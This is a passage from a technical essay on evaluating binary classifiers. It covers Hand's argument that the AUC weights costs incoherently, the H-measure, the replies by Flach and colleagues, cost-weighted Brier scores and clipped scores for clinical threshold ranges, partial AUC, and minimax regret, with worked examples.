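The AUC equals an expected loss for users who flag a given share of cases. Hand (2009) found in *Measuring classifier performance* that it is also an average loss for users who instead choose the best threshold for their costs, but that the weight on each cost then depends on the model. Comparing two models by AUC therefore means making different assumptions about costs for each, which Hand calls incoherent. If he is right, many published comparisons are in doubt. He later estimated that over 6,000 scientific papers a year used the AUC around 2012. Retail banks in Britain and the EU mostly evaluate their credit scorecards by the Gini coefficient, which is 2·AUC − 1.

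### From best thresholds to a weight on costs

As in the loss Q, Hand assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the cost of an error doesn't depend on how far the score is from the threshold. He also assumes that users know c by the time they act and then choose the threshold with the lowest loss. People comparing models often don't know c yet, so they average the loss at the best threshold over c, using a weight w(c) that expresses their beliefs about the likely costs.

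Now suppose that w happens to be the distribution of the model's own scores. The algebra is shortest for calibrated scores, which is how Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, present it. The best threshold is then c itself. Let f(c) = πf₁(c) + (1−π)f₀(c) be the density of all scores. Calibration means that a share c of the cases with score c are positive, so

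c·f(c) = π f₁(c) and (1−c)·f(c) = (1−π) f₀(c).

Putting w = f into the average loss gives

L = ∫ 2[ c(1−π) FPR(c) + (1−c) π FNR(c) ] f(c) dc = 2π(1−π) [ ∫ FPR(c) f₁(c) dc + ∫ FNR(c) f₀(c) dc ].

The first integral on the right is the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive. The second is the chance that a random positive scores below a random negative, which is the same event. Each equals 1 − AUC, and so

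L = 4π(1−π)(1−AUC).

(Hand's own formula is half as large, because his costs sum to 1.)

Nobody disputes this result, but some object to f. Two models for the same problem have different score distributions, so the formula averages their losses over different costs. But a missed cancer is equally bad whether a logistic regression or a decision tree missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers to decide who is taller. Hand and Anagnostopoulos acknowledge that Jørgen Hilden had noticed the problem in 1991, although they didn't know of his work in 2009.

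If the ROC curve has dents, Hand replaces it with its convex hull, and the formula then holds for the area under the hull. On real data the weight becomes a set of spikes, one for each segment of the hull. Of the ten card payments in the previous section, two had a pooled fraud probability of 1, three had 2/3, three had 1/3 and two had 0. The weight is therefore 0.2 at each of c = 0 and c = 1, and 0.3 at each of c = 1/3 and c = 2/3. The best-threshold loss is zero at c = 0 and c = 1, and 0.2 at c = 1/3 and c = 2/3. Its weighted average is 0.12, which is 1 minus the pooled AUC of 0.88.

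Hand considers the spikes a further problem, since hardly anyone believes that c can take only a few separate values. The spikes at the ends are also odd, because they put two fifths of the weight in this example on users for whom one of the two errors costs nothing, and these users don't need a model.

### Models A and B under each other's weights

Model A's scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so its weight on costs is uniform. Model B gives 70% of cases a score of 2/7 and 30% a score of 1, so its weight is 0.7 at c = 2/7 and 0.3 at c = 1. Model B's loss is 2/7 at c = 2/7 and zero at c = 1, so its weighted average loss is 0.20.

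| Weight on costs | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the distribution of A's scores) | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| 0.7 at 2/7 and 0.3 at 1 (the distribution of B's scores) | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| Each model's own, as in the AUC | 0.167 | 0.200 |

Model B has the lower loss under the first weight, and model A has the lower loss under the second. AUC uses A's loss under the first weight and B's loss under the second, which puts A ahead.

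Each model's own weight is unfavorable to it here, since the model does worse than its rival under that weight. The weight is high at the costs where many of the model's cases lie right at the threshold, and those cases are the hard ones to decide.

The two figures of 0.143 are equal for a reason. In a calibrated model, a case with probability p costs a user with cost proportion c

2[ min(c, p) − cp ],

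which stays the same if c and p trade places. The loss of A averaged over B's scores must therefore equal the loss of B averaged over A's scores. Suppose now that A has the lower loss under both weights. Its loss under its own weight is then below the shared figure, and B's loss under its own weight is above it, so A also has the higher AUC. For calibrated models on the same population, the AUC can contradict one of the two weights but never both at once. This makes it less arbitrary than the comparison with inches and centimetres suggests. But neither weight need resemble the costs that a user actually faces.

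The weights matter only when the ROC curves cross, because a model whose curve never falls below the other's is at least as good at every cost. Crossing seems common. Hand cites an experiment in which a single classifier dominated the rest on only one of ten datasets. He also argues that developers usually compare a model with a slightly modified version of itself, and two nearly equal curves are likely to cross.

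### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to fix w in advance and use it for every model. Let L be the best-threshold loss averaged over w, and L₀ the average loss of someone who ignores the model, flagging everyone when c is below π and no one when it is above:

L₀ = 2 [ (1−π) ∫₀^π c·w(c) dc + π ∫_π¹ (1−c)·w(c) dc ].

The H-measure is

H = 1 − L/L₀.

The H measure is 0 when the scores don't separate the classes at all and 1 when they separate them perfectly. Hand and Anagnostopoulos interpret it as the fraction by which a model's loss is lower than that of a useless model.

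Hand wants researchers to choose a w that suits their problem, and also to report H with a standard weight so that others can compare results. He proposed the Beta(2,2) density, 6c(1−c), as the standard weight. It is highest at c = 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends. He preferred it to a uniform weight because extreme costs seem less likely than moderate ones. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later moved the peak of the default weight to c = π.

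With balanced classes and the Beta(2,2) weight, L₀ is 0.3125. A's loss under this weight is 0.200 and B's is 0.172, so H is 0.36 for A and 0.45 for B. H therefore ranks B above A, the opposite of AUC's ranking.

To compute H from data, one finds the convex hull, works out the range of c over which each of its corners is the best choice, and integrates the loss times the weight over each range. The ten payments have three corners that matter:

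- the loss is 0.6c for c up to 1/3, which contributes 0.033,
- it is 0.2 from there to 2/3, where the Beta distribution has 48% of its weight, which contributes 0.096,
- it is 0.6(1−c) above 2/3, which contributes another 0.033.

The sum is 0.163, and H is 1 − 0.163/0.3125 = 0.48.

H is closely related to several earlier measures. If all the weight is on a single known c, H is one minus Ferrer's normalised loss at the best threshold. Lombardo and colleagues describe H as extending a known-cost metric to uncertain costs. If the weight is uniform, H is the percentage by which the best thresholds reduced the loss in the previous section, 62% for naive Bayes and 16% for the decision tree. Hand and Anagnostopoulos note that Buja and colleagues derived a more general form of H in 2005, starting from boosting.

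Hand gives three invented ROC curves to show how far AUC and H can differ. The first two both have an AUC of 0.75, but H is 0.293 for the first and 0.286 for the second. AUC's implicit weight at c = 1/2 is about 0.7 for the first and zero for the second. The third curve has a deep dent and an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, but it has the highest H, 0.348, because the best thresholds avoid the dent.

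His one example with real data uses a small set of bank customers with good and bad outcomes. A logistic regression on age, number of children, other dependents and whether the customer had a phone had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. A second regression, on the value of the customer's home and various debts and outgoings, had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. The second model is therefore better by AUC but worse by H.

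The example shows that the two measures can disagree on real data, but it is weak evidence that the model with the higher H is better. Both models reduce the loss by less than 4%. Some of that reduction may be due to chance, because computing H involves choosing thresholds on the same data. With a uniform weight and balanced classes, scores unrelated to the class would have an average H of about 0.04 on 100 cases and 0.006 on 1,000. A difference of 0.003 between two poor models is too small to act on.

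### The reply: users may not find the best threshold

Flach and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the premise that users choose the best threshold, which they call "a very strong assumption". Users may never have heard of ROC curves, and a threshold that was best on validation data may not be best on new cases. So they ask what the AUC measures when thresholds may not be optimal.

Flach and colleagues answer with the random quota, which uses Hand's score distribution f differently. Hand uses f to weight the costs, and each cost determines a threshold. Flach and colleagues use the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, so f describes how often each threshold comes up. The costs have a separate, uniform distribution. The expected loss is then half of Hand's average plus a constant that depends only on π. All models are now evaluated under the same costs and quotas, so the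 objection that AUC uses different costs for different models no longer applies.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues extend the reply to users who flag a share 1−c of cases. They say that many people in machine learning misread Hand as having shown that the AUC is flawed in general, when his objection concerns only the best-threshold rule. Hand told them that his 2009 paper itself allows for thresholds chosen independently of cost.

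Flach and colleagues also think H is unnecessary. Drummond and Holte had already proposed the area under the cost curve, which is the loss at the best threshold averaged over a uniform distribution of the skew z. H is a rescaled version that averages over c instead of z and uses a Beta(2,2) weight instead of a uniform one. Flach and colleagues don't think either choice is better justified than the original. The Beta weight turns the straight lines of a cost plot into curves, and Hand concedes that it is arbitrary. Averaging over c also makes H depend on prevalence, unlike the AUC. Hand says H has to depend on prevalence because the loss depends on how many cases there are in each class. Flach and colleagues answer that skew takes account of prevalence, yet the average over skew doesn't change with it.

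Hand's argument on this last point is stronger when the prevalence is known, because the actual loss at a given c depends on it. Someone who expects to use the model in many populations with different prevalences has more reason to average over skew.

### Incoherent or inappropriate

Hand and Anagnostopoulos responded in their 2013 paper on when the AUC is a suitable measure. They start by removing costs from the argument. Suppose people judge a model simply by its accuracy, and don't know which threshold its users will choose. With calibrated scores, the threshold is a probability. If it has the same distribution as the model's scores, the average accuracy is

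π²/2 + (1−π)²/2 + 2π(1−π)·AUC,

which is 0.667 for A and 0.650 for B. The difficulty is the same as before. For A, this average treats every probability threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For B, the only possible thresholds are 2/7 and 1. But people who want to act at a probability of 90% have no reason to change their minds because the probability came from a random forest and not from a logistic regression. So the AUC's defenders can't escape the objection just by refusing to talk about costs.

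They then concede that it makes sense to use different probability thresholds with different models when a fraud team can check only a fixed share of payments. With a quota of 10%, the team would check a payment to which A gives a fraud probability of 0.95, but would not check two thirds of the payments to which B gives a probability of 1. Because the quota is the same for every model, the AUC is coherent in this setting.

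For quotas, they object to the assumption that every share is equally likely, which they call "seldom if ever appropriate". They conclude that the AUC is either incoherent or inappropriate, depending on how people use the model, and recommend H or some other measure in both cases.

This seems right for case-by-case decisions but less convincing for quotas. H is based on the assumption that users can flag as many cases as their costs justify, which a team with a fixed workload can't do. Hand and Anagnostopoulos mention better alternatives for such teams, including averages over a narrower range of shares and the partial AUC, which is the area under only part of the curve. A referee pointed out to them that the partial AUC can be coherent or incoherent, depending on how people choose the range and the thresholds within it.

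### Equal weight on shares or on probabilities

A paper from November 2026 puts the dispute in simpler terms. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, starts from Youden's index, J(t) = TPR(t) − FPR(t), and shows that the AUC and the Brier score are both built on averages of it over all thresholds. They differ in how much each threshold counts:

- AUC = 1/2 + the average of J when every share of cases flagged counts equally,
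- 1 − Brier score / [π(1−π)] = the average of J when every probability threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally, provided the model is calibrated.

The left-hand side of the second line is the Brier skill score, the proportion by which a model reduces the Brier score compared with giving every case the score π.

For model A, J(t) is 2t(1−t). Its scores are evenly spread, so a threshold of t flags a share 1−t of cases, and J averages 1/3 whether we average over thresholds or over the share flagged. The AUC is therefore 0.5 + 1/3, or 0.833, and the Brier score is 0.25 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.167.

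B has only one useful cutoff, between the "no" and the "yes" cases, where J is 0.6. Every probability threshold between 2/7 and 1 leads to this cutoff, so it has 5/7 of the weight in the second average, and the skill score is 0.43. In the first average its weight is only 1/2, the difference between the average rank of the tied "yes" cases (0.85) and that of the tied "no" cases (0.35). The average of J is then 0.30, and the AUC is 0.80. So the AUC and the Brier score disagree about A and B only because they weight B's one useful cutoff differently.

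Hand's objection and the reply to it both follow from this comparison. A threshold on the share flagged and a threshold on the probability each mean the same thing for every model, but the relation between them differs from model to model. For example, approving every loan applicant with at least a 90% chance of repaying might mean approving the top 60% under one model and the top 40% under another. Weighting all shares equally therefore weights probabilities unequally, and those weights depend on the model.

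Baranovski also proposes a decision-weighted AUC for people who know how they will act. It weights each pair of a positive and a negative case by how differently the decision maker treats the two, whereas ordinary AUC weights all pairs equally. If the policy is a simple cutoff, only pairs with one case on each side of it count, and the measure is the share of those pairs in which the positive is flagged.

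His example is a lender who scores ten applicants, five of whom will repay, and has money for three loans. One model has an AUC of 0.80 and puts two repayers and one defaulter in its top three. Another has an AUC of 0.72 and puts repayers in all three top places. The first model has the higher AUC because it better orders the applicants who will get no loan. The decision-weighted AUC is 8/11, or 0.73, for the first model and 1 for the second.

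Decision-weighted AUC is open to Hand's objection too, because the number of pairs that a policy splits can depend on the model. Baranovski shows this with a lender who has five repayers and five defaulters as applicants, and approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. With one model, the lender approves only one applicant, a repayer. The policy splits five pairs, all correctly, so the decision-weighted AUC is 1. With another model, the lender approves three repayers and one defaulter. The policy then splits 14 pairs, 12 of them correctly, so the decision-weighted AUC is 0.86.

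Baranovski therefore recommends comparing models by what he calls the policy Youden index, the share of positives that the policy acts on minus the share of negatives it acts on. The index is 0.2 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, which reverses their order.

Whether this order is right depends on the costs. The second model accepts two more repayers and one more defaulter, which is an improvement only if a bad loan costs less than twice what a good loan earns. Under the costs in Elkan's German loan data, where a default is five times as bad as a lost good customer, the errors cost 4 with the first model and 7 with the second. The first model is better, so the policy Youden index ranks the two in the wrong order. Baranovski suggests weighting the false positive rate by a cost ratio when the user knows one, but someone who knows both the policy and the costs can compute Q without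 averaging over thresholds.

Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, agree that averaged measures have a limited role. They say that both the AUC, which Hand criticised, and his own H measure are for people who have to choose a model before they know the threshold, and that the ranking may not hold at the threshold they end up using.

### Which premise each side rejects

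All of these authors could accept that costs depend on the problem, not the model. Flach and colleagues reject the premise that users find the best threshold for their costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos reject the rule that Flach and colleagues propose instead, because they doubt that anyone behaves as if they were equally likely to flag any share of cases.

Hand had already pointed out in 2009 that, except in special cases, one can't give all models both the same distribution of costs and the same distribution of specificity, the share of negatives correctly classified. He keeps the cost distribution the same because users choose specificity but not costs. That is a good argument for a doctor deciding about one patient. But a fraud team may be limited to 200 checks a day, and each model's error rates follow from that limit. The team can't choose the threshold that would minimize its expected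 loss, so Hand's premise fails.

The exchange has consisted mostly of proofs and small examples, and the remaining disagreement is largely about how hospitals, banks and others set their thresholds in practice. H also has a problem here, because it assumes that users reach thresholds that are hard to find on small samples. This matters less when scores are calibrated, because t = c is then the best threshold and needs no search.

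That also limits how well the reply defends the AUC for case-by-case decisions. Of the rules that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues link to the AUC, only the one that flags a share 1−c of cases depends on the user's costs. A user who trusts a model's probabilities and has no quota to fill would have no reason to follow that rule.

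## Which costs to average over

Hand's remedy for the AUC is to fix one weight on costs and use it for every model, but that still leaves the choice of the weight. For models A and B, this choice determines which one wins:

| Weight on c | Mean of c | Share of weight between 0.05 and 0.20 | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (Brier score) | 0.50 | 15% | 0.167 | 0.143 |
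| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 10% | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.50 | 12% | 0.188 | 0.161 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | 49% | 0.145 | 0.171 |
| Triangle from 0.05 to 0.20, peak at 0.10 | 0.117 | 100% | 0.102 | 0.117 |
| Uniform from 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.125 | 100% | 0.108 | 0.125 |

B wins under the three symmetric weights, and A wins under the three that concentrate on users who fear misses.

### Ready-made weights

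Comparing models by the Brier score gives half the weight to users who think a false alarm is worse than a miss, a view few people in cancer screening hold. The uniform weight also means that an error in a probability counts the same whatever the true risk. Hoessly (2025) calculates in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a forecast that is off by ε adds ε² to the expected score. Reporting a 2% risk as 7% therefore raises the expected score as much as reporting a 50% risk as 55%, but for a doctor who refers patients at 3%, only the first error changes the decision.

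Hand's original default, Beta(2,2), puts 0.3% of its weight below NICE's referral threshold of 3%, compared with 3% for the uniform weight. Extreme cost ratios are common in medicine, though Hand thought them unlikely.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos changed the default after hearing from researchers with very unbalanced data, one of whom had 32 positives per 100,000 cases. With such data, assigning every case to the larger class would be nearly optimal if the costs were equal. They therefore proposed Beta(1+π, 2−π), which peaks at c = π and tends to give errors on the smaller class the higher cost.

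This weight peaks at π, but its two parameters always sum to 3, so its mean is (1+π)/3, which is never below 1/3. At the MASAI prevalence of 0.0075, about 94% of the weight lies above 0.03 and the mean is 0.34, so a missed cancer is on average only about twice as bad as a false alarm. They also considered Beta(2, 1/π), which has a mean of 0.015 at that prevalence, but rejected it because swapping the names of the two classes doesn't produce the mirror image of the weight.

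Their general formula lets the user supply a best guess g and a number k that expresses confidence in it:

α = (k−2)g + 1, β = (k−2)(1−g) + 1.

With g = 0.03, the default k = 3 gives a mean of 0.34, and k = 100 gives 0.039. Someone who really believes that c is about 0.03 therefore has to raise k a long way above its default. (The paper also states that the new default reduces to Beta(2,2) for balanced classes. By its own formula it reduces to Beta(1.5, 1.5), and k = 4 would be needed for Beta(2,2).)

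A bigger problem is the assumption that prevalence is evidence about costs. Smits objected to the same assumption in Youden's index, and Flores and colleagues see no principled reason to use prevalence as an estimate of the cost ratio. For fraud detection, the default may be better than a symmetric weight, but only because the rare events people build models for are often serious.

### Weights that people supply

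According to Flores and colleagues, Adams and Hand observed in 1999 that experts can rarely name an exact cost ratio but can often give plausible bounds. Adams and Hand asked for the lowest, highest and most likely values, which together define a triangular weight like the one in the table. Their index records which model performs better at each cost, but not by how much.

Comparing models only by how often each has the lower loss can favor the one with the higher average loss. Suppose c is uniform between 0 and 0.7. Model A has the lower loss over 57% of that range, but its average loss is 0.187 and B's is 0.178, because the gap is larger where B is better.

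*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) uses Beta weights that clinicians can shape. Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) both peak at c = 1/8, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, but Beta(3,15) is narrower. A narrow weight suits a group of patients with similar preferences, or an analyst who is fairly sure of the costs. Zhu, Zheng and Chan suggest finding the weight by showing doctors a set of patients with their estimated risks, asking which ones they would treat, and building the distribution of thresholds from the answers.

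In one simulation by Zhu and colleagues, two calibrated models have the same AUC and the same Brier score to three decimals, but under a Beta(2,5) weight, which emphasises low thresholds, one has a 24% lower loss than the other. They also compared weights on data from men under surveillance for prostate cancer, with some simulated variables added. Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) ranked the models the same way, and the uniform weight ranked them differently. They conclude that a roughly suitable weight is enough.

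Flores and colleagues object that doctors can't easily supply the spread of a Beta distribution, and that its peak depends on the scale. Beta(2,8) peaks at c = 1/8, but the same distribution plotted against the log-odds of c peaks at c = 1/5, so a doctor's "most likely value" could mean either.

Another option is to infer the weight from what doctors already do. Baranovski cites Talluri and Shete, who estimated the distribution of thresholds from observed clinical decisions. This works only to the extent that the doctors judged the risks correctly. A doctor who treats a patient with a 5% risk may have a low threshold, or may have thought the risk was 20%.

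A weight can express uncertainty about a single c or describe a population whose members have different values of c, and the integral is the same either way. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, younger cancer patients might choose surgery at a 10% risk of progression and older ones at 20%, so a younger and an older patient who both have a 15% risk would get different advice. Averaging Q over these two thresholds uses the whole population's error rates at each. If age also affects the risk, the average will be wrong, and it is better to calculate the loss for younger patients at 0.1 and for older patients at 0.2.

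### The medical objection to the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, describe a cancer operation after which 20% of patients have cancer in nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly benign, and missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so a sensible risk threshold for removing them is low, perhaps 5%. They compare two yes/no tests, four versions of a risk model with an AUC of 0.75, and the policies of treating everyone and no one.

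| Test, model or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Average loss, c from 0.05 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 95% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.072 | 0.15 |
| Model that overstates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.042 | 0.18 |
| Test with 50% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.19 |
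| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.000 | 0.20 |
| Model that understates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Model that severely understates risk | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.30 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.35 |

The first three columns of figures are theirs. The last column is the average of Q, which for each of the four models is interpolated between the model's net benefits at 5%, 10% and 20%.

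The Brier score ranks the specific test well above the sensitive one, although the specific test misses half of the cancers. It also ranks treating no one above treating everyone, and the model that understates risk above the one that overstates it, although overstating risk is the safer mistake here. Net benefit at a 5% threshold reverses all three rankings.

The tests' Brier scores count a "yes" as a probability of 1 and a "no" as 0. Assel and colleagues also used the observed share of cancers among patients with each result as the probability, as with model B, and the more specific test still had the better score, 0.117 against 0.139. When they raised the prevalence to 70% and made unnecessary treatment the greater harm, the Brier score favoured the more sensitive test, which was again the wrong one. They also cite a real study of Zika diagnosis in which a test with 29% sensitivity and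 97% specificity had a much better Brier score than one with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity.

They argue from these rankings and don't discuss the range of thresholds that the Brier score averages over. Zhu and colleagues explain that uniform weighting puts most of the weight on thresholds that are irrelevant to the decision. Flores and colleagues interpret the critique the same way.

Hoessly defends the Brier score as a measure of how close forecasts are to the true probabilities, and leaves clinical usefulness to a later step. Assel and colleagues accept part of this, saying that they have no general argument against the Brier score and use it themselves in early model development. However, Schervish's theorem makes the two steps hard to separate, because a developer who uses the Brier score to choose between models has already decided how much thresholds of 5% and 90% matter.

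Assel and colleagues call net benefit a proper scoring rule, and Hoessly says it is not strictly proper. Both are right, because at a single threshold, reporting a different probability can score as well as reporting the true one. This doesn't matter if a user's threshold really is 5%, but it does if it might be 20%.

### A Brier score for a range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues keep the Brier score's method but average only over plausible costs. Let the cost c be uniform between a and b, and let ŝ be the score s clipped to that range, so that scores below a become a and scores above b become b.

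A negative with score s harms the users whose c is between a and s, each of whom pays 2c. A positive harms those whose c is between s and b, who each pay 2(1−c). The two totals are

∫ₐ^ŝ 2c dc = ŝ² − a² and ∫_ŝ^b 2(1−c) dc = (1−ŝ)² − (1−b)².

The terms ŝ² and (1−ŝ)² are the squared errors of the clipped score. The terms a² and (1−b)² are the squared errors that a perfect model would have after clipping, since its scores of 0 and 1 become a and b. The average loss is therefore

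L = [ Brier score of the clipped scores − Brier score of the clipped labels ] / (b − a).

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the clipped labels have a Brier score of (0.05² + 0.80²)/2 = 0.32125. Clipping turns both of B's scores, 2/7 and 1, into 0.20, so B gives everyone the same score. Its clipped Brier score is 0.34, and its loss is (0.34 − 0.32125)/0.15 = 0.125. Clipping leaves A's scores between 0.05 and 0.20 unchanged. A's clipped Brier score is 0.337375, and its loss is (0.337375 − 0.32125)/0.15 = 0.1075. A therefore has the lower loss over this range, although B has the lower full Brier score, 0.143 against 0.167.

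B therefore does no better here than flagging everyone. Assel and colleagues' specific test has a similar weakness, which the full Brier score hides.

The formula above is correct for Q, but it is too large by a factor of 2 when costs sum to 1, as they do in the paper. The paper's theorem for the full Brier score is too large by the same factor. This doesn't affect rankings, but the printed theorems are worth checking before implementation.

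Their version for log loss spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of c between a and b. A negative contributes log(1−a) − log(1−ŝ), and a positive contributes log b − log ŝ. The loss is the average of these contributions over cases, divided by the width of the interval in log-odds and multiplied by 2 for costs that sum to 2. The printed theorem omits the minus sign of the log loss, so its losses are negative, and picking the lowest value would select the worst model. For c between 0.05 and 0.20, the corrected formula gives 0.096 for A and 0.110 for B. Both are lower than before because this weight favours the low end of the interval.

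A third theorem gives average net benefit over the interval. In the paper's formula, the loss for a positive is s, but it should be 1 − s. With s, a model would gain by giving positives low scores.

Net benefit can also be averaged, but this compares patients differently. Suppose treatment has a burden C for anyone who gets it, and untreated disease does harm L. The net cost of a false positive is then C and that of a miss is L − C, so the two sum to L. Averaging Q therefore treats untreated disease as equally bad for all patients, who differ only in how much they mind the treatment. Averaging net benefit instead holds L − C fixed, so every sick patient gains the same from treatment. Flores and colleagues prefer the first assumption because, they argue, men considering prostate cancer treatment may agree about the value of survival but disagree about living with the side effects. Over a range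 as narrow as 5% to 20%, the two averages rarely disagree. A's average net benefit is 0.438, and B's is 0.427.

In a repeat of the comparison by Assel and colleagues, the clipped score ranked the tests almost exactly as net benefit at 5% did, except for treating everyone, which does well at 5% and badly at 20%. The repeat isn't exact. Its "well calibrated" model has a worse Brier score than a model that has the same ranking but understates risk, which can't happen if the first model is calibrated. But the figures for the yes/no tests and the two fixed policies are correct, and so is the conclusion.

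One drawback of the interval is that a cost just inside it gets full weight and one just outside gets none. Another is that the clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, so it doesn't penalize miscalibration outside the interval, however severe. Flores and colleagues treat this as an advantage in their paper on clinical priorities, since a model needs to be calibrated only at the thresholds clinicians use. But it becomes a problem if another clinic with different thresholds adopts the model.

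### Thresholds for tamoxifen

Flores and colleagues tested the method on the decision to prescribe tamoxifen, which lowers the risk of breast cancer but has side effects. Guidelines recommend it above a certain risk, but sources disagree on the threshold. Older standards use 1.66%, many papers use 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force uses 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on a large American screening dataset: two logistic regressions, one with breast density and one without, and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They retuned one XGBoost version during training for a decision threshold of 2%.

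| Metric | Logistic, no density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Clipped Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Clipped log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The retuned model has by far the worst full Brier score and log loss, but its loss is 18% lower than the other models' over the range of thresholds that guidelines use. It still leads when the bounds of that range change moderately. The lead disappears as the range widens towards 0 to 1, because the model's loss rises steeply at higher thresholds.

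The clipped Brier scores appear to be totals over the interval, not divided by its width of 0.0134. Dividing by the width gives an average loss of 0.049 for the three ordinary models and 0.041 for the retuned one. The paper doesn't compare these losses with the loss from giving tamoxifen to every woman, which is 2c(1−π) and averages at most 0.047 here. The three ordinary models therefore do worse than treating everyone. A calibrated model can't do worse, so their probabilities must be wrong in the range that matters.

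This strengthens the case for the clipped score, because the full Brier score did not reveal the problem. The case for retuning is weaker. Recalibrating the ordinary models might have closed the gap, since two of them rank women slightly better than the retuned one does, and the retuned model's advantage over treating everyone is only about 10%.

### Part of the ROC curve

Researchers who want to ignore irrelevant thresholds often use the partial AUC, which dates from work by McClish in 1989. It usually averages the true positive rate over a limited range of false positive rates, such as 0 to 10%. Over that range, A's average is 0.37 and B's is 0.62.

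The same range of costs can correspond to different ranges of false positive rates for different models. Users with c between 0.05 and 0.20 flag between 64% and 90% of negatives with A, and all of them with B. Someone who picked the range 0 to 10% because "false alarms should be rare" would have chosen B, the wrong model for these users.

Flores and colleagues try to repair this by limiting the range of thresholds. They add the area under the relevant part of the curve to the area beside it. For a calibrated model, the sum is a simple function of the expected loss for costs between a and b. But those costs are again weighted by the distribution of the model's own scores, so Hand's objection still applies. A's scores are evenly spread, so its average weights the costs uniformly. B has no scores between 0.05 and 0.20, so its average doesn't exist. Flores and colleagues recommend the clipped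 Brier score or log loss instead, and I see no reason to disagree when scores are probabilities.

Partial AUC makes more sense when the false positive rate is the constraint. For instance, a screening programme might have funds to recall at most 3% of healthy women. The average sensitivity over false positive rates up to 3% is then meaningful, though it is still not an expected cost.

### Models that win at every cost

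Two models can be compared without choosing a weight if one's loss curve is never above the other's, because that model then has lower or equal expected loss under every weight. By Schervish's theorem, it is also at least as good on every proper scoring rule.

In 2016 Ehm and colleagues named a plot of this kind the Murphy diagram. For yes/no outcomes it plots the average loss of users who set t = c against c, so it is the Brier curve up to scale. In 2024 Dimitriadis and colleagues recommended showing it in a "triptych" with a reliability diagram, which compares the forecasts with observed frequencies, and the ROC curve. The three plots show overall loss, calibration and ranking separately, so a reader can see why one model beats another.

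Recalibration gives an example of dominance. When model A's developer squared its scores, the loss rose from c(1−c) to 2c(1−√c). The difference is c(1−√c)², which is positive at every c between 0 and 1, so the original scores are preferable whatever the costs.

One classifier rarely dominates another over the whole range, as Hand pointed out. Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams (2024), in *Measuring classification performance*, call such dominance the strongest possible result of a comparison, but their own example doesn't show it. On 221 test cases from a diabetes dataset, the ROC curve of a linear classifier lies mostly, but not entirely, above that of a method that classifies each person by the most similar people in the training data. With so few test cases, chance could produce either a crossing like this one or an apparent dominance.

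But averaging is unnecessary if the curves don't cross within the range of plausible costs. A is better than B at every c below 0.4, so everyone who agrees that c is between 0.05 and 0.20 should choose A, whether they prefer a uniform, triangular or log-odds weight. Similarly, in the example from Assel and colleagues, the sensitive test has a lower loss than the specific one at every c below 0.20, and the two tie at 0.20. It is therefore sensible to agree on the range first, then look at the curves, and choose a weight only if they cross inside it.

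A committee with thirty candidate models can't easily read thirty overlapping curves on a plot, and an automated search needs a single number to optimise. The curves also don't show how likely each cost is, so readers may give too much attention to a large gap at an implausible c.

### Minimising the worst regret

Decision theorists have another way to avoid a weight. At each c, a model's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best available model at that c. The minimax rule chooses the model whose largest regret is smallest. (Flores and colleagues use "regret" differently, for the loss itself.)

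If c can be anything from 0 to 1, A's largest regret is 0.090, at c = 0.7, and B's is 0.082, at c = 2/7, so the rule picks B. If c is between 0.05 and 0.20, A's regret is zero and B's is up to 0.04, so the rule picks A. Minimising the worst loss instead of the worst regret would pick A even over the full range, since A's loss is never above 0.25 and B's reaches 0.286.

The rule appeals to someone who has bounds on c but no idea how likely the values between them are, or who will have to defend the choice of model to the user it suits least. Unlike averaging, it limits how much any user can lose through that choice.

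However, a single extreme cost can determine the choice, so the bounds matter even more than they do for a clipped score. The result also depends on the unit of cost. In the calculation above, the two costs sum to 2. If we instead fix the cost of a false alarm at 1 and vary the cost of a miss, the largest regrets are 0.068 for A and 0.143 for B, and the rule now picks A. With an average, we can offset a change of unit by changing the weight, but the minimax rule has no weight to change.

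Finally, the rule's choice between two models can depend on a third. Suppose model C, the mirror image of B, catches every positive and flags 40% of negatives. With all three available and c anywhere from 0 to 1, the largest regret is 0.090 for A and 0.171 for both B and C. Adding C therefore changes the choice from B to A, even though C itself isn't chosen.

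## When the class ratio in use differs from the test data

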